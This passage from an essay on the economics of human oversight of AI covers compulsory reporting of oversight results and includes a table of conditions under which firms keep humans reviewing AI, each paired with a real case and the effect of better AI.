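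Compulsory reporting might change behaviour as well as reveal it. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, which then fell by about 8% relative to those of European peers. A similar rule for oversight would need to require companies to report results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, because a company could satisfy a looser rule by writing that a human is in the loop.

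### Does better AI strengthen or weaken each condition?

| Condition | Real case | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| People catch errors that AI misses | Human–computer chess teams, which lost their clear advantage at some unknown point | Weakens it, though people who can gather new information may stay useful for longer |
| Errors are costly and land on the firm | The awards against Air Canada and Tesla | Weakens it if errors become rarer, but strengthens it if firms give AI bigger decisions |
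| Insurers charge less for good oversight | Harbor's plan to monitor and insure AI agents | May strengthen demand for monitoring, but weakens the case for having people do it |
| Customers pay for a person | Professional chess, and Klarna's return to human agents | Changes little where the person is the attraction, but weakens it where customers mainly want a good answer |
| The contest is slow or weak | Fifth Third Bank's human underwriters | Weakens it, because rivals' advantage in cost and speed grows |
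| All rivals bear the same duty | Two pilots on every airliner | Leaves competitors equal, but increases the savings from repealing or evading the rule |
| Oversight at a higher level is enough | Preset limits on automated trading | Strengthens it by making faults rarer, but weakens it if faults become harder to recognise or AI makes more decisions before anyone notices |
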